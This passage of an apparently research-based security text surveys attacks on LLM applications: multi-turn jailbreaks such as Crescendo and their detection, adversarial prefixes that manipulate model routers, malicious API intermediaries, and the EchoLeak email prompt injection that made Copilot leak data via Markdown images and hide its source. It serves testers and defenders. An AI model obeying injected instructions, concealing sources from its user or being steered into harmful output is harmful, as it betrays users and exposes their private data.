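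Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against the protected model and 64.2% of the time against the same model without the defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 20 attempts at each of ten goals, with up to ten turns and ten retreats per attempt. The 3.8% and 54.2% figures come from tests with different requests and judges, so the gap between them is only approximate. The automated judge also did not always apply the researchers' definition of success. The fall from 64.2% to 54.2% is a fairer measure of the defence's effect, because both figures come from the same test. The defence cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal but made little difference on most.

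To find out why, the researchers trained a classifier on the model's internal activity during thousands of single exchanges, some harmful and some harmless. It classified new examples with more than 99% accuracy. They then applied it to the final, harmful answers from five Crescendo conversations they had carried out by hand, keeping each answer the same and changing only the text before it. As they included more of the conversation, the classifier generally marked fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, and in most cases the sharpest drop came from adding a single earlier exchange. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request, the classifier marked many more tokens as harmful.

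Bullwinkel and colleagues got nearly identical results when they pasted the whole conversation into one user message, so it made almost no difference who appeared to have written the earlier text. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that role tags have little effect. When Bullwinkel and colleagues hid the model's earlier replies, the harmful share rose in some conversations and barely changed in others. The replies therefore account for part of the effect, but the attacker's innocent wording matters too.

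Five conversations are a small sample. The classifier was also trained only on single exchanges, so it may have responded to some other difference between long and short conversations. Either way, it had not learned to recognise the same harm at the end of a conversation.

### Length or order

Multi-turn attacks might succeed because models become less likely to refuse as a conversation gets longer, whatever its topic. Alternatively, success might depend on the order of the requests, with each one making the model more likely to comply with the next. These explanations are hard to separate because carefully ordered attacks also tend to be long.

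Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tried to separate the effects of gradual escalation and repeated asking in *SoK*, a review completed in August 2026. They tested Foot-in-the-Door (FITD), a relative of Crescendo that also begins with safe, related topics and gradually becomes more sensitive. They compared it with asking directly and with persistent rephrasing, in which the attacker slightly rewords the request after each refusal, for a similar number of turns.

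| Approach | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Persistent rephrasing | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Organised escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Rephrasing raised the direct request's success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while escalation raised it by 39 to 62. Extra turns alone did not produce the larger gain. However, persistent rephrasing is an imperfect test of the effect of conversation length, because it fills the conversation with refusals rather than the helpful answers that escalation produces, and those refusals may make the model more likely to refuse again.

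A second experiment avoids this problem. Before the final harmful request, the researchers asked a fixed number of preparatory questions, each labelled by severity. The questions either became steadily more severe, stayed at low severity, or came in random order.

| Target model | Rising severity | Low severity throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
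| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Rising severity was never worse than the alternatives, but on three models it tied with one of them. Mild questions worked as well on the two Vicuna models, so harmless context can be enough to break a weak model. Order made the clearest difference on Llama 3. Some of the smaller gaps, such as 72% against 66% on Gemma 2 9B, could be due to chance.

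The best pace of escalation also depends on the model. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues kept the number of steps and the final severity the same and varied only how quickly the severity rose. On Llama 3, an even rise succeeded 68% of the time, while a slow start followed by a late jump succeeded 96% of the time. On Qwen2, the even rise succeeded every time, while the late jump succeeded only 28% of the time. A tester who tries only one pace can therefore badly underestimate the risk.

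He and colleagues found a similar pattern in attacks by a model they had trained. Successful conversations usually began with safe messages and became more harmful later. Failed ones were often too direct too early or too mild near the end. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B sometimes succeeded after an early refusal, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

The models in both tables date from 2023 and 2024. Companies already knew about these attacks when they trained newer models, so the tables cannot show whether order still matters as much. The review tested one newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, in a separate experiment. With equal numbers of turns and retries, attacks that followed a fixed plan succeeded 27% of the time, and attacks in which several AI agents planned and revised the conversation succeeded 47%. This suggests that adapting to the model still helps, but the experiment did not compare order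 with length.

### How much history an attack needs

If conversation length were the main reason these attacks succeed, deleting the early messages should usually make them fail. In October 2026, Wei, Lee and Erichson tested this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, using two automated attacks. In X-Teaming, several language models plan and carry out the conversation, while TROJail uses one attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers took successful conversations, deleted the first messages and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new chat where the target wrote new replies.

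Let v be the attack's original score and v(k) its score when the attacker sends only the last k messages. Wei, Lee and Erichson define the effective horizon as the smallest k for which

v(k) ≥ v − ε

where ε is the largest drop in score they allow. For attacks of three or more turns, the effective horizon averaged between 50 and 60% of the original length. In 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, it averaged 51%. For two-turn attacks, the averages were 73% for X-Teaming and 68% for TROJail. A two-turn attack can only need half its messages or all of them, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases.

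The early messages may still have been necessary for finding the later ones, because the attacker wrote each message after seeing how the target replied. The method also slightly favours short horizons, because it tries several lengths and counts the shortest that works. A lucky reply can therefore make a sequence look sufficient. The researchers suggest repeating the replays.

Crescendo's messages rely more heavily on earlier replies than those in either of these attacks. For example, a final request to use "it" in a paragraph makes no sense alone, and deleting one early step in the swearing test cut the chance of compliance from 99.9% to 17.3%. When He and colleagues deleted one exchange at a time from the start or middle of their successful attacks, the attack failed after 47.1% of these deletions and still worked after the rest.

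A long history can even make an attack less likely to succeed. In another experiment, Wei, Lee and Erichson gave five more turns to attacks that had failed after five, in one of three ways. The attacker continued from the end of the failed conversation, returned to its most promising point with all the earlier messages, or returned to that point with only the messages needed to reach it. On GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming had succeeded 13.8% of the time before the extra turns. Continuing from the end raised this to 22.0%, returning with the full history raised it to 25.1%, and returning with the shortened history raised it to 33.9%. The shortened history also did best on the other five models, which included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

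This result is hard to explain if a conversation's length is what weakens the model. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because finding the shorter history takes extra replays, which give the attacker more chances. For testers, the result means that an attack that fails at the end of a conversation may work from an earlier point in it.

### Comparing attacks under equal limits

Researchers usually choose the number of turns and retries that suits their own attack, as well as the judge. Zhang, Wei and colleagues removed these differences in *MT-JailBench* (May 2026) by running five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests. They first ran each attack with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted an attack as successful only if three different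 judges agreed.

| Attack | GPT-4o, original settings and judge | GPT-4o, equal limits and three judges | GPT-5, original settings and judge | GPT-5, equal limits and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |

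Crescendo ranked fourth of the five attacks on GPT-4o under the original conditions and first under equal conditions. On GPT-5, it rose from last to second, behind X-Teaming. Success rates on GPT-4o ranged from 17.6% to 67.3% even though every attack had the same limits, so the number of turns cannot explain the differences.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts of the attacks to see which mattered most. Replacing Crescendo's way of writing messages with another attack's substantially reduced its success rate, while changing how retries and restarts were handled had smaller effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming both write each message after reading the target's reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance and repair them only after a failure.

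Limiting only the number of exchanges and retries barely reduced FITD's success rate, but requiring three judges to agree removed most of it, a drop of 59 to 69 percentage points depending on the model. This matters for the comparison of length and order because Li, Wulianghai and colleagues used FITD as their organised attack. Escalation tends to produce polite answers on the right topic, which a lenient judge may count as successes even if they contain nothing harmful. Direct requests and rephrasing tend to produce plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. A lenient judge would therefore exaggerate the advantage of escalation. The experiment with preparatory questions used a different attack, so its results do not depend on FITD.

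### What a monitor can see

A company that runs a chatbot can monitor conversations as they happen. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish three levels of observation by how much text the monitor can analyze together.

When the monitor checks one message at a time, it has only the latest request or reply. In the discount-code example, that might be a customer asking for another example like the second one, which looks ordinary. The monitor can detect the code in the chatbot's reply if it checks outputs, but it cannot detect that the customer has been working towards it.

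A session-level monitor covers the whole conversation, including the steady movement from promotions in general to this shop's code, so it can reveal Crescendo and most other attacks that take place within a single conversation. It can update its risk estimate after every message and call for a review as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. To capture the retreats as well, it has to keep messages that the user edited or deleted, because a saved copy of the final conversation would show the attack without any refusals.

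Some attacks are visible only when several sessions are linked. A customer could ask for the first half of the code in one chat and the second half in another, then join them outside the application. An attacker can also run many versions of a conversation at once and continue the most promising one. The monitor can link sessions by account name, but an attacker can avoid this by using several accounts, and storing and comparing conversations reduces users' privacy. If the application has memory, text from one session can also influence the next.

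A broader view therefore gives the monitor more evidence, but it also gives it more harmless text to sort through.

### False alarms in conversation-level detection

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) extends a single-message detector called GradSafe to whole conversations. GradSafe pairs a message with a word of agreement, such as "Sure", and calculates the gradient this produces in the model. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the detector scores each message by how closely its gradient matches that direction. The extended version scores groups of consecutive user messages and gives the conversation the highest score of any group. It runs before the model answers and does not use its replies.

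The researchers tested the detector on the 537 MHJ conversations. They measured the chance that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were 183 written by a language model, but 0.76 when they were 2,000 from real users. A threshold chosen on the model-written conversations flagged more than 90% of the harmless conversations from real users.

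Real users discuss sensitive subjects, get angry and change topic, whereas the artificial conversations were short and polite. Sheta and colleagues also matched the real conversations to the attacks in length, so the detector could not use length to tell them apart either. With realistic data, the detector did best when it scored each message separately. Adding earlier messages weakened the harmful signal by mixing it with ordinary text.

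The detector did much worse on Crescendo. On 149 successful automated attacks, it did no better than guessing when it scored each message separately. When it scored longer groups of messages together, the attacks often scored lower than ordinary conversations. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Crescendo keeps the user's messages close to ordinary conversation until the model produces the harmful text, and this detector reads only the user's messages. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B; on Qwen2.5-7B, the detector could hardly separate attacks from harmless conversations.

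This is only one method tested on two small models, so it does not show that conversation-level detection is impossible. A detector that also reads the model's replies has more information. One such system, TurnGate, decides at every turn whether to let the conversation continue or block it. Wei, Lee and Erichson trained versions of it that gave different weight to later turns, and found that the blocking threshold mattered more. The versions differed at a standard threshold, but performed almost equally when each used a threshold chosen for it on separate validation data.

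Even a good detector produces many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless conversations will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Staff could review that many alarms, but automatic blocking would stop about 11 harmless conversations for every attack it caught.

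### What a tester has to report

Success rates for multi-turn attacks mean little without the limits under which the tester obtained them. For their survey *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recorded each attack result together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts allowed. Where studies differed too much on these points, they did not compare the numbers. For a conversation, the number of attempts has several parts:

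- **Turn limit.** The report should give the maximum number of messages in a conversation and, for each success, the turn at which it happened.
- **Retries.** It should give the number of times the attacker could reword a refused message, and state whether the refusal stayed in the context window.
- **Resets.** It should state how often the attacker could start a new conversation or return to an earlier point, and whether anything learned in one conversation carried over to the next.
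- **Stopping rule.** It should state whether the conversation ended at the first success, and whether the judge examined every reply or only the last.

The total number of messages sent to the target is also useful for roughly comparing attacks that divide their effort differently. Crescendomation could use 100 rounds on a single task, so a tester with ten rounds should not expect to reproduce its 98% success rate. The report should give the share of conversations that succeeded and the share of goals reached at least once.

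The stopping rule affects false positives as well as costs. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as successes, a test that examines one harmless reply has a 2% chance of recording a false success. A test that examines up to ten independent harmless replies, stopping at the first apparent success, has an 18% chance. Longer conversations can therefore look more dangerous just because the judge has more chances to make a mistake.

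For the shop's chatbot, a finding might state that the tester held 50 conversations of up to ten messages each, allowed three rewordings per refused message, deleted refusals from the conversation history and did not restart any conversations. It might then report that the chatbot revealed the full code in six conversations, the earliest at the fourth message. The judge could be a program that searches for the exact code, which produces almost no false positives. It would miss the code if the chatbot spelled it backwards or gave it one letter at a time, so a person should also read a sample of the conversations marked as failures.

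Testers can replay large collections of multi-turn attacks after a model is repaired. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 such attacks, each two to six messages long, covering 2,665 harmful goals. But saved messages don't adapt to the repaired model's answers. If the model's third answer no longer contains a list, a saved fourth message asking about "the second one" will fail for a reason unrelated to security. The tester therefore has to rerun the attack from the beginning, with the same limits, and generate new messages in response to the new answers.

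## Manipulating a router's choice of model

If an application uses a router to choose which model answers each query, an attacker can try to manipulate that choice. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found that adding ten meaningless tokens to the start of easy questions could make a router send most of them to its most expensive model. The same method can also push questions towards a model with weaker safeguards.

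### How a router scores a query

Application developers usually pay for a model by the token, and a strong model can cost many times as much as a weak one, so sending easy questions to the weak one saves money. Several companies sell this routing as a service, and one, Martian, advertised savings of up to 98%.

The simplest routers choose between two models. The router computes a score S(q) for each query q, which is higher when the query seems to need the strong model. It then compares the score with a threshold t:

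S(q) ≥ t: use the strong model

S(q) < t: use the weak model

Developers set the threshold t by scoring a sample of typical queries. If they want half of queries to go to the strong model, they use the median score. The sample has to resemble the real queries. Shafran and colleagues found that, even without an attack, a threshold based on general chat questions sent about 98% of school maths and multiple-choice questions to the strong model.

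Scoring must use little compute, or it would cancel out the savings from routing, so most routers use a small classifier. The classifier scores the whole text, including words unrelated to the question. Suppose a router sends anything scoring above 0.5 to the strong model, and a question about a shop's opening hours scores 0.2. If added text raises the score to 0.6, the strong model will answer the question, even though the question is no harder.

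Shafran and colleagues find such text with a simple search that starts from ten copies of one token. Each step picks a position at random, tries 32 random replacements and keeps the version with the highest router score. Nasr and colleagues described the same loop of proposing, scoring and selecting, but with a judge providing the score. The researchers ran the search without attaching a question, so an attacker can reuse the prefix on any query.

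Telling the router that a question is difficult usually failed, because a classifier does not follow instructions the way a language model does. All four instructions that the researchers tried had the opposite effect on one router, which sent every maths question to the weak model.

### How many queries changed route

The main tests used four open-source routers and three sets of questions: open-ended, multiple-choice and school maths. The researchers developed ten prefixes for each router with full knowledge of how it worked. They also searched for prefixes that lowered the score instead of raising it. The table gives the range across the three sets of questions.

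| Router | How it scores a query | Weak-model queries moved to the strong model | Strong-model queries moved to the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | Finds which model did better on similar past queries | 90–100% | 9–48% |
| Matrix factorisation | Uses a learned formula for how well each model suits the query | 78–100% | 67–78% |
| BERT classifier | Uses a small language model to predict which answer will be better | 100% | 29–80% |
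| LLM scoring | Uses a larger language model to rate the query's difficulty | 73–95% | 1–5% |

An attacker who doesn't know the target router can develop a prefix on a different one. When Shafran and colleagues tested this on each pair of routers, the prefixes moved an average of 70% of weak-model queries to the strong model. Doubling the prefix to 20 tokens raised the average to 81%. On multiple-choice questions, the results ranged from 16% to 82%, depending on the pair. The developers had trained all four routers on the same data, which probably made the prefixes transfer more easily.

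Commercial routers were a harder test because the researchers did not know how they worked. Unify was set to choose between GPT-4o and the cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. The prefixes moved 79 to 91% of Mixtral's queries to GPT-4o, depending on which open-source router the researchers had used to develop them. NotDiamond sent 82% of queries to GPT-4o without the prefixes, which moved only 15 to 21% of the rest. OpenRouter normally sent 96% of queries to a Llama model. Nine of the 40 prefixes moved all of the Llama model's queries to GPT-4o, and the researchers could not explain why only some prefixes worked. The tests date from late 2024, so these companies may have changed their routers since.

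The added text did little harm to the answers. On maths questions, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, because the strong model was better at maths. Scores on the other two sets barely changed. A few responses mentioned the jumbled text, but most of these still answered the question.

### What redirection costs

Suppose an application normally sends half of its 100,000 monthly queries to a strong model and half to a weak one, at invented prices of $0.02 and $0.001 per query. The attacker's prefix moves 94% of the weak model's queries to the strong model, about the average Shafran and colleagues achieved when they knew the router.

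| Queries with the prefix | Strong-model queries | Weak-model queries | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50,000 | $1,050 |
| One in ten | 54,700 | 45,300 | $1,139 |
| All | 97,000 | 3,000 | $1,943 |

The bill cannot quite double in this example because the strong model already handles half the queries. If it normally handled only 4%, the bill would be $176, and moving every query to the strong model would raise it to $2,000, more than 11 times as much. The share of queries that normally go to the strong model explains much of the difference between the commercial routers. The prefixes raised the cost of the test questions by a factor of about 1.7 on Unify, while the nine that worked on OpenRouter raised it by a factor of more than eight.

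An attacker can normally add a prefix only to their own queries, so the middle row is more realistic than the last unless the attacker sends most of the traffic. Changing other people's queries would require intercepting them, and an attacker who can do that has more damaging options. The attacker may also be a customer on a low flat price who uses the prefix to get the strong model for every question, wanting better answers rather than a bigger bill for the company.

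### Defences against added text

Shafran and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The random-looking prefixes stood out. For one router, a suitable threshold caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. The researchers then changed the search to favour prefixes with ordinary perplexity. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the queries with one of the new prefixes. Across all routers and question sets, the new prefixes still moved between 51% and 100% of weak-model queries to the strong model.

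The researchers also considered having another language model inspect or rephrase every query, but the extra call could cost as much as routing saves. A router could instead flag users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often, but some of those users will have hard questions, and an attacker can avoid detection by opening new accounts.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*RerouteGuard*, 2026) trained a small detector that compares each query with four ordinary ones and takes a majority vote. It caught almost every query altered by three known methods and flagged, on average, less than 2.5% of ordinary queries. They then attacked the detector and the router together. Attackers who could see only the two systems' scores never succeeded. Those who could also calculate gradients rerouted 26 to 32% of queries, compared with 86 to 99% without the detector. The tests against fixed attacks had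 therefore overstated the detector's strength, as they had for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, but it still gave substantial protection.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a majority vote among the four routers. It made almost no difference, because a prefix that worked on one router usually worked on the others.

### Sending a harmful request to a weaker model

A higher bill harms the application's owner, but an attacker can also harm other people by lowering the score so that a harmful request goes to a model with weaker safeguards. Zhang and colleagues measured this risk with 250 prompts, consisting of 50 harmful requests, each in its plain form and in four jailbroken versions. GPT-4o, the strong model, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and Mixtral 8x7B to 76%.

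If a share w of the prompts goes to the weak model, and the routing is unrelated to how well each prompt works, the expected rate of harmful answers is

w × 76% + (1 − w) × 10.4%

With half the prompts on each route, the formula gives a harmful rate of 43.2%, and the measured rate for the matrix factorisation router was 42.8%. The best attack on that router sent 96.2% of prompts to Mixtral and raised the harmful rate to 73.4%, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The attacks were less effective on the other three routers, where the highest rates were between 50.8% and 58.9%.

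Switching from GPT-4o alone to the two-model system raised the harmful rate by about 32 percentage points even without an attack, and manipulating the router added another 31. A detector that blocks every manipulated query would prevent only the second increase. To prevent the first, the developer also has to strengthen the weak model's safeguards or place an equally strict guardrail in front of it.

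A router can also consider safety when it chooses a model. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* describes a router called SCRouter that sends security-sensitive queries to more robust models. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found that this kind of routing gained little on categories of harm missing from the training data. Their router reduced the rate of harmful responses by an average of 1 to 3 percentage points compared with always using the model that had been safest on the training data, and in most cases it chose that same model for every request.

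Safety routing is even less suited to indirect prompt injection, because the router chooses a model before the agent fetches the malicious text. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router of this kind would reduce harm on AgentDojo by at most two percentage points. Little harm was left to remove in that test, so the limit could be higher elsewhere.

### Routers in products since GPT-5

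OpenAI introduced a router to a very large audience when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's explicit wishes, such as a request to think hard. The design therefore let users influence the choice. Fortune's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash* (2025) reported that users disliked the router.

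The security company Adversa AI claimed that users could also exploit this influence by adding a short phrase, such as a request for speed, which made the router send harmful requests to a weaker model that then answered them. It also estimated that routing saved OpenAI $1.86 billion a year. SecurityWeek reported both claims. Zhang and colleagues repeated both claims too, but did not test GPT-5 in their experiments.

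The claim is plausible, since ordinary phrases changed the route in some of Shafran and colleagues' tests. But a harmful answer does not prove that a different model wrote it, because the added phrase might also make the original model more likely to comply. A tester needs the routing log or direct access to each model to tell which happened. If the strong model refuses the exact text when tested directly and the weak model answers it, routing is the more likely cause.

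Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has also used routing as a safeguard. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) reported that ChatGPT was sending some prompts to an undocumented safety model. Lex is a pseudonymous user, so this is weak evidence about how the system worked.

Lotfi, Karim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Agentic AI* that someone could also plant a backdoor in a router's training data or weights before a company installs it. They cite research that found similarity-based routers harder to fool than trained ones. However, the prefixes in Shafran and colleagues' tests still moved at least 90% of weak-model queries to the strong model on the similarity-based router, so this design is not a sufficient defence.

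### Intermediaries that can read and change traffic

Developers also use the term "API router" for a service that connects an application to several model suppliers. (An API is the interface through which one program uses another.) The service receives the application's query, attaches its own account details, forwards the query to a supplier and returns the answer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that such services also spread the load across accounts and switch to another when one fails. Encryption protects each connection, but the service decrypts the traffic in between, so it can read or change everything without having to manipulate a score.

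*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free intermediaries. Nine inserted malicious code into the responses. Seventeen touched login credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency using a planted key. The sample came from online marketplaces and public communities, so these rates may not apply to large, established services.

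An altered response is most dangerous when an agent can run commands on a developer's computer. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed responses on their way to four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Without extra protection, none of the agents stopped any attack. A list of permitted actions and a review by another language model each helped, but neither prevented every attack. The supplier's model may have behaved perfectly each time, so further safety training would not fix the problem.

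A more reliable fix would be for the supplier to sign each response, so that the application could detect any change. According to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues found no major supplier that signed its tool requests. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the intermediary inside protected hardware. Companies can also run the intermediary themselves, but they still have to check what they install. Fu and colleagues note that in March 2026, attackers released two credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source intermediary.

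Intermediaries can also deliver something other than what the customer ordered. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 services offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with the official versions. It flagged nine services whose answers differed enough from the official ones, including seven of the ten that charged less than the official price. A flag does not prove that a service substituted another model, because changed instructions or settings can also affect answers. On a retest 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of service and model gained or lost a flag, so a single check is not enough.

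Four services returned tool requests when the researchers had disabled tools, but none did so in the second round. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical queries. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of those five, and it had charged for the extra tokens. They found no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses, but they used simple, harmless requests that might not trigger an attack.

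### What a tester checks

Fallback is the glue code's rule for what to do when the chosen model is unavailable. It may retry the same model, switch to another or return an error. An attacker who can trigger a switch does not need to fool the router. At GPT-5's launch, for example, smaller versions of the models took over once a user hit a usage limit, so anyone could reach them by sending enough queries. Testers should simulate an outage, a timeout and an exhausted allowance, then rerun the regression set on whichever model takes over. They should also make the guardrail fail, to see whether the application blocks queries or lets them through unchecked.

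Every route needs equally effective guardrails and the same permission checks. Testers can force each query down every route, including those that normal traffic rarely uses, and compare the results as they would compare two versions of a model. A single attack success rate for the whole application can hide a weak route. If a model that complies with 76% of harmful prompts receives only 2% of them, it adds about 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate, but an attacker who can choose that route can expect 76% of harmful prompts to succeed.

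The logs should record the score, the threshold, the model the router selected, the model and version that answered, and the reason for any fallback. Lotfi and colleagues found that current monitoring frameworks do not include routing records. Without these records, a developer may try to repair the strong model when the weak one wrote the harmful answer. The model name in a response does not prove which model answered if an intermediary supplied the name. Shafran and colleagues excluded Martian from their results because it appeared to ignore their list of models, and its responses did not identify which model had answered.

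Spending limits should apply to each user as well as to the whole application. The tester sends queries that reach the strong model until the limit takes effect, and checks that an alert goes out and the charges stop. The tester should also check whether using up a shared budget switches everyone to the weak model, because an attacker could then downgrade other people's queries. Limits for each user reduce this risk, though an attacker with many accounts can still get around them.

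## EchoLeak and attacks through retrieved documents

An attacker who manipulates a router has to send queries to the application. Retrieval also gives influence to people who can't log in at all, because the application may place their documents or emails in the context window. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, found that a stranger's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's private data to an outside server. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for its office software. Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak, and Microsoft disclosed it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. (A CVE is a public identifier for one specific software vulnerability.)

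*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025, for Aim Labs) describes an indirect prompt injection in which the attacker emails the victim instructions for Copilot. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open the email or click a link, but the attack still requires them to ask Copilot about a topic that the email appears to cover. Copilot then retrieves the email and follows its instructions, and its answer includes an image whose web address contains private data. The victim's browser requests the image, and the attacker reads the data in the server's log.

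### How retrieval selects text

Copilot can search the user's mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint sites. Microsoft has not published the details of Copilot's search engine, but a typical RAG system compares the embedding of the user's question with the embeddings of stored chunks and retrieves the closest ones, called the nearest neighbours.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for a toy example. Suppose the first number reflects how much a text concerns time off and the second how much it concerns money. An employee asks how many days of leave she gets, and the question's embedding is (0.9, 0.1). A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings a and b:

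similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction, and it falls as the directions diverge.

| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Complete guide to leave", from a stranger's email | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.994 |
| Company leave policy | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.991 |
| Pay during parental leave | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.781 |
| Expenses policy | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.323 |

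If the application retrieves two chunks, it picks the stranger's guide and the real leave policy. Without the email, it would have picked the leave policy and the chunk on parental pay. The search ignores who wrote a chunk and whether it is true.

### How one email matched many questions

An email about a single topic has one embedding, so Copilot would retrieve it for only a few questions. Ravia describes two ways around this, which he calls "RAG spraying". The attacker can send many emails on different topics, or one very long email that the system will cut into many chunks.

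Aim Labs chose the long email. The researchers first considered making random spelling changes, which alter a text's embedding but leave it readable to a language model. On one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy was as low as 0.7, lower than that between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But the researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not calculate which changes would cover the most questions. Instead, they divided the email into sections, gave each a heading on a common office topic such as induction or leave, and repeated the same instructions under every heading. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia does not report how often.

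### The controls that failed

Several controls stood between the email and the outside server, and each relied on a false assumption. The public CVE record does not describe Microsoft's repairs. The best account of possible repairs is *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study based on public information.

Copilot could use anything in an employee's mailbox to answer a question, even though anyone can send an employee an email. Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant answer from internal sources by default and use external ones only when the user asks for them.

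Microsoft's injection filter then failed to flag the email. Microsoft calls the filter an XPIA classifier, after "cross-prompt injection attack", its name for indirect prompt injection. The filter depended on malicious instructions appearing to address an AI system, so Aim Labs worded them as a request to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Developers can retrain a classifier on such emails, but Ravia notes that good training data is scarce. Ordinary business email is also full of requests to the reader, so a stricter classifier would block legitimate mail.

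Once the email was in the context window, the model could follow the email's request for the most sensitive information there, which could include the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The design relied on outside text only supplying facts for an answer. One fix, called Spotlighting, is to mark external text and tell the model not to obey it, but Nasr and colleagues defeated this method with adaptive attacks. Reddy and Gujral also suggest a stricter rule that each answer draw on either internal or external sources, but not both.

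An output filter was supposed to remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, in which a link's address can appear beside its text or further down the page under a label. The filter recognised only the first form, so the attack used the second. The filter also missed images written this way, which made the attack worse because a browser requests an image automatically, while a link needs a click. A sound fix has to find addresses with the same program that displays the answer, so that the filter cannot miss a form that the display accepts.

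The browser provided another control, the content security policy (CSP), in which a web page lists the domains from which the browser may load images and other material. Copilot's list consisted largely of Microsoft domains, on the assumption that requests to them would go no further. Aim Labs found a SharePoint service on the list that would fetch any address it received, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did the same without an invitation, so the browser sent the private data to Teams, and Teams passed it to the attacker's server. This is a server-side request forgery, like the one Microsoft's red team found in a video application. The fix is to restrict which addresses such a service will fetch or to remove the service from the list.

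Copilot normally cites the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the victim. The attacker asked the reader not to mention the email, giving compliance as the reason, and Copilot left it out of the sources. This control failed because the model selected which sources to show. The software around the model can instead display the retrieved documents from its own record of the search.

Reddy and Gujral also made a table showing which fixes they expect to stop which steps of the attack, though they ran no experiments. They predict that strict limits on outgoing requests would prevent the zero-click leak and that marking external text would not. The table lists an internal-only default as insufficient, but elsewhere they write that EchoLeak fails by design if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The second statement is correct for this attack,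 because an email that stays out of the context window cannot instruct the model.

### What is known about exploitation

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published the CVE on 11 June. It said in its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that it had fully mitigated the vulnerability, that customers did not need to act and that nobody had exploited it. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), three days after publication the US cybersecurity agency CISA had also recorded no exploitation, but it judged that an attacker could automate the attack.

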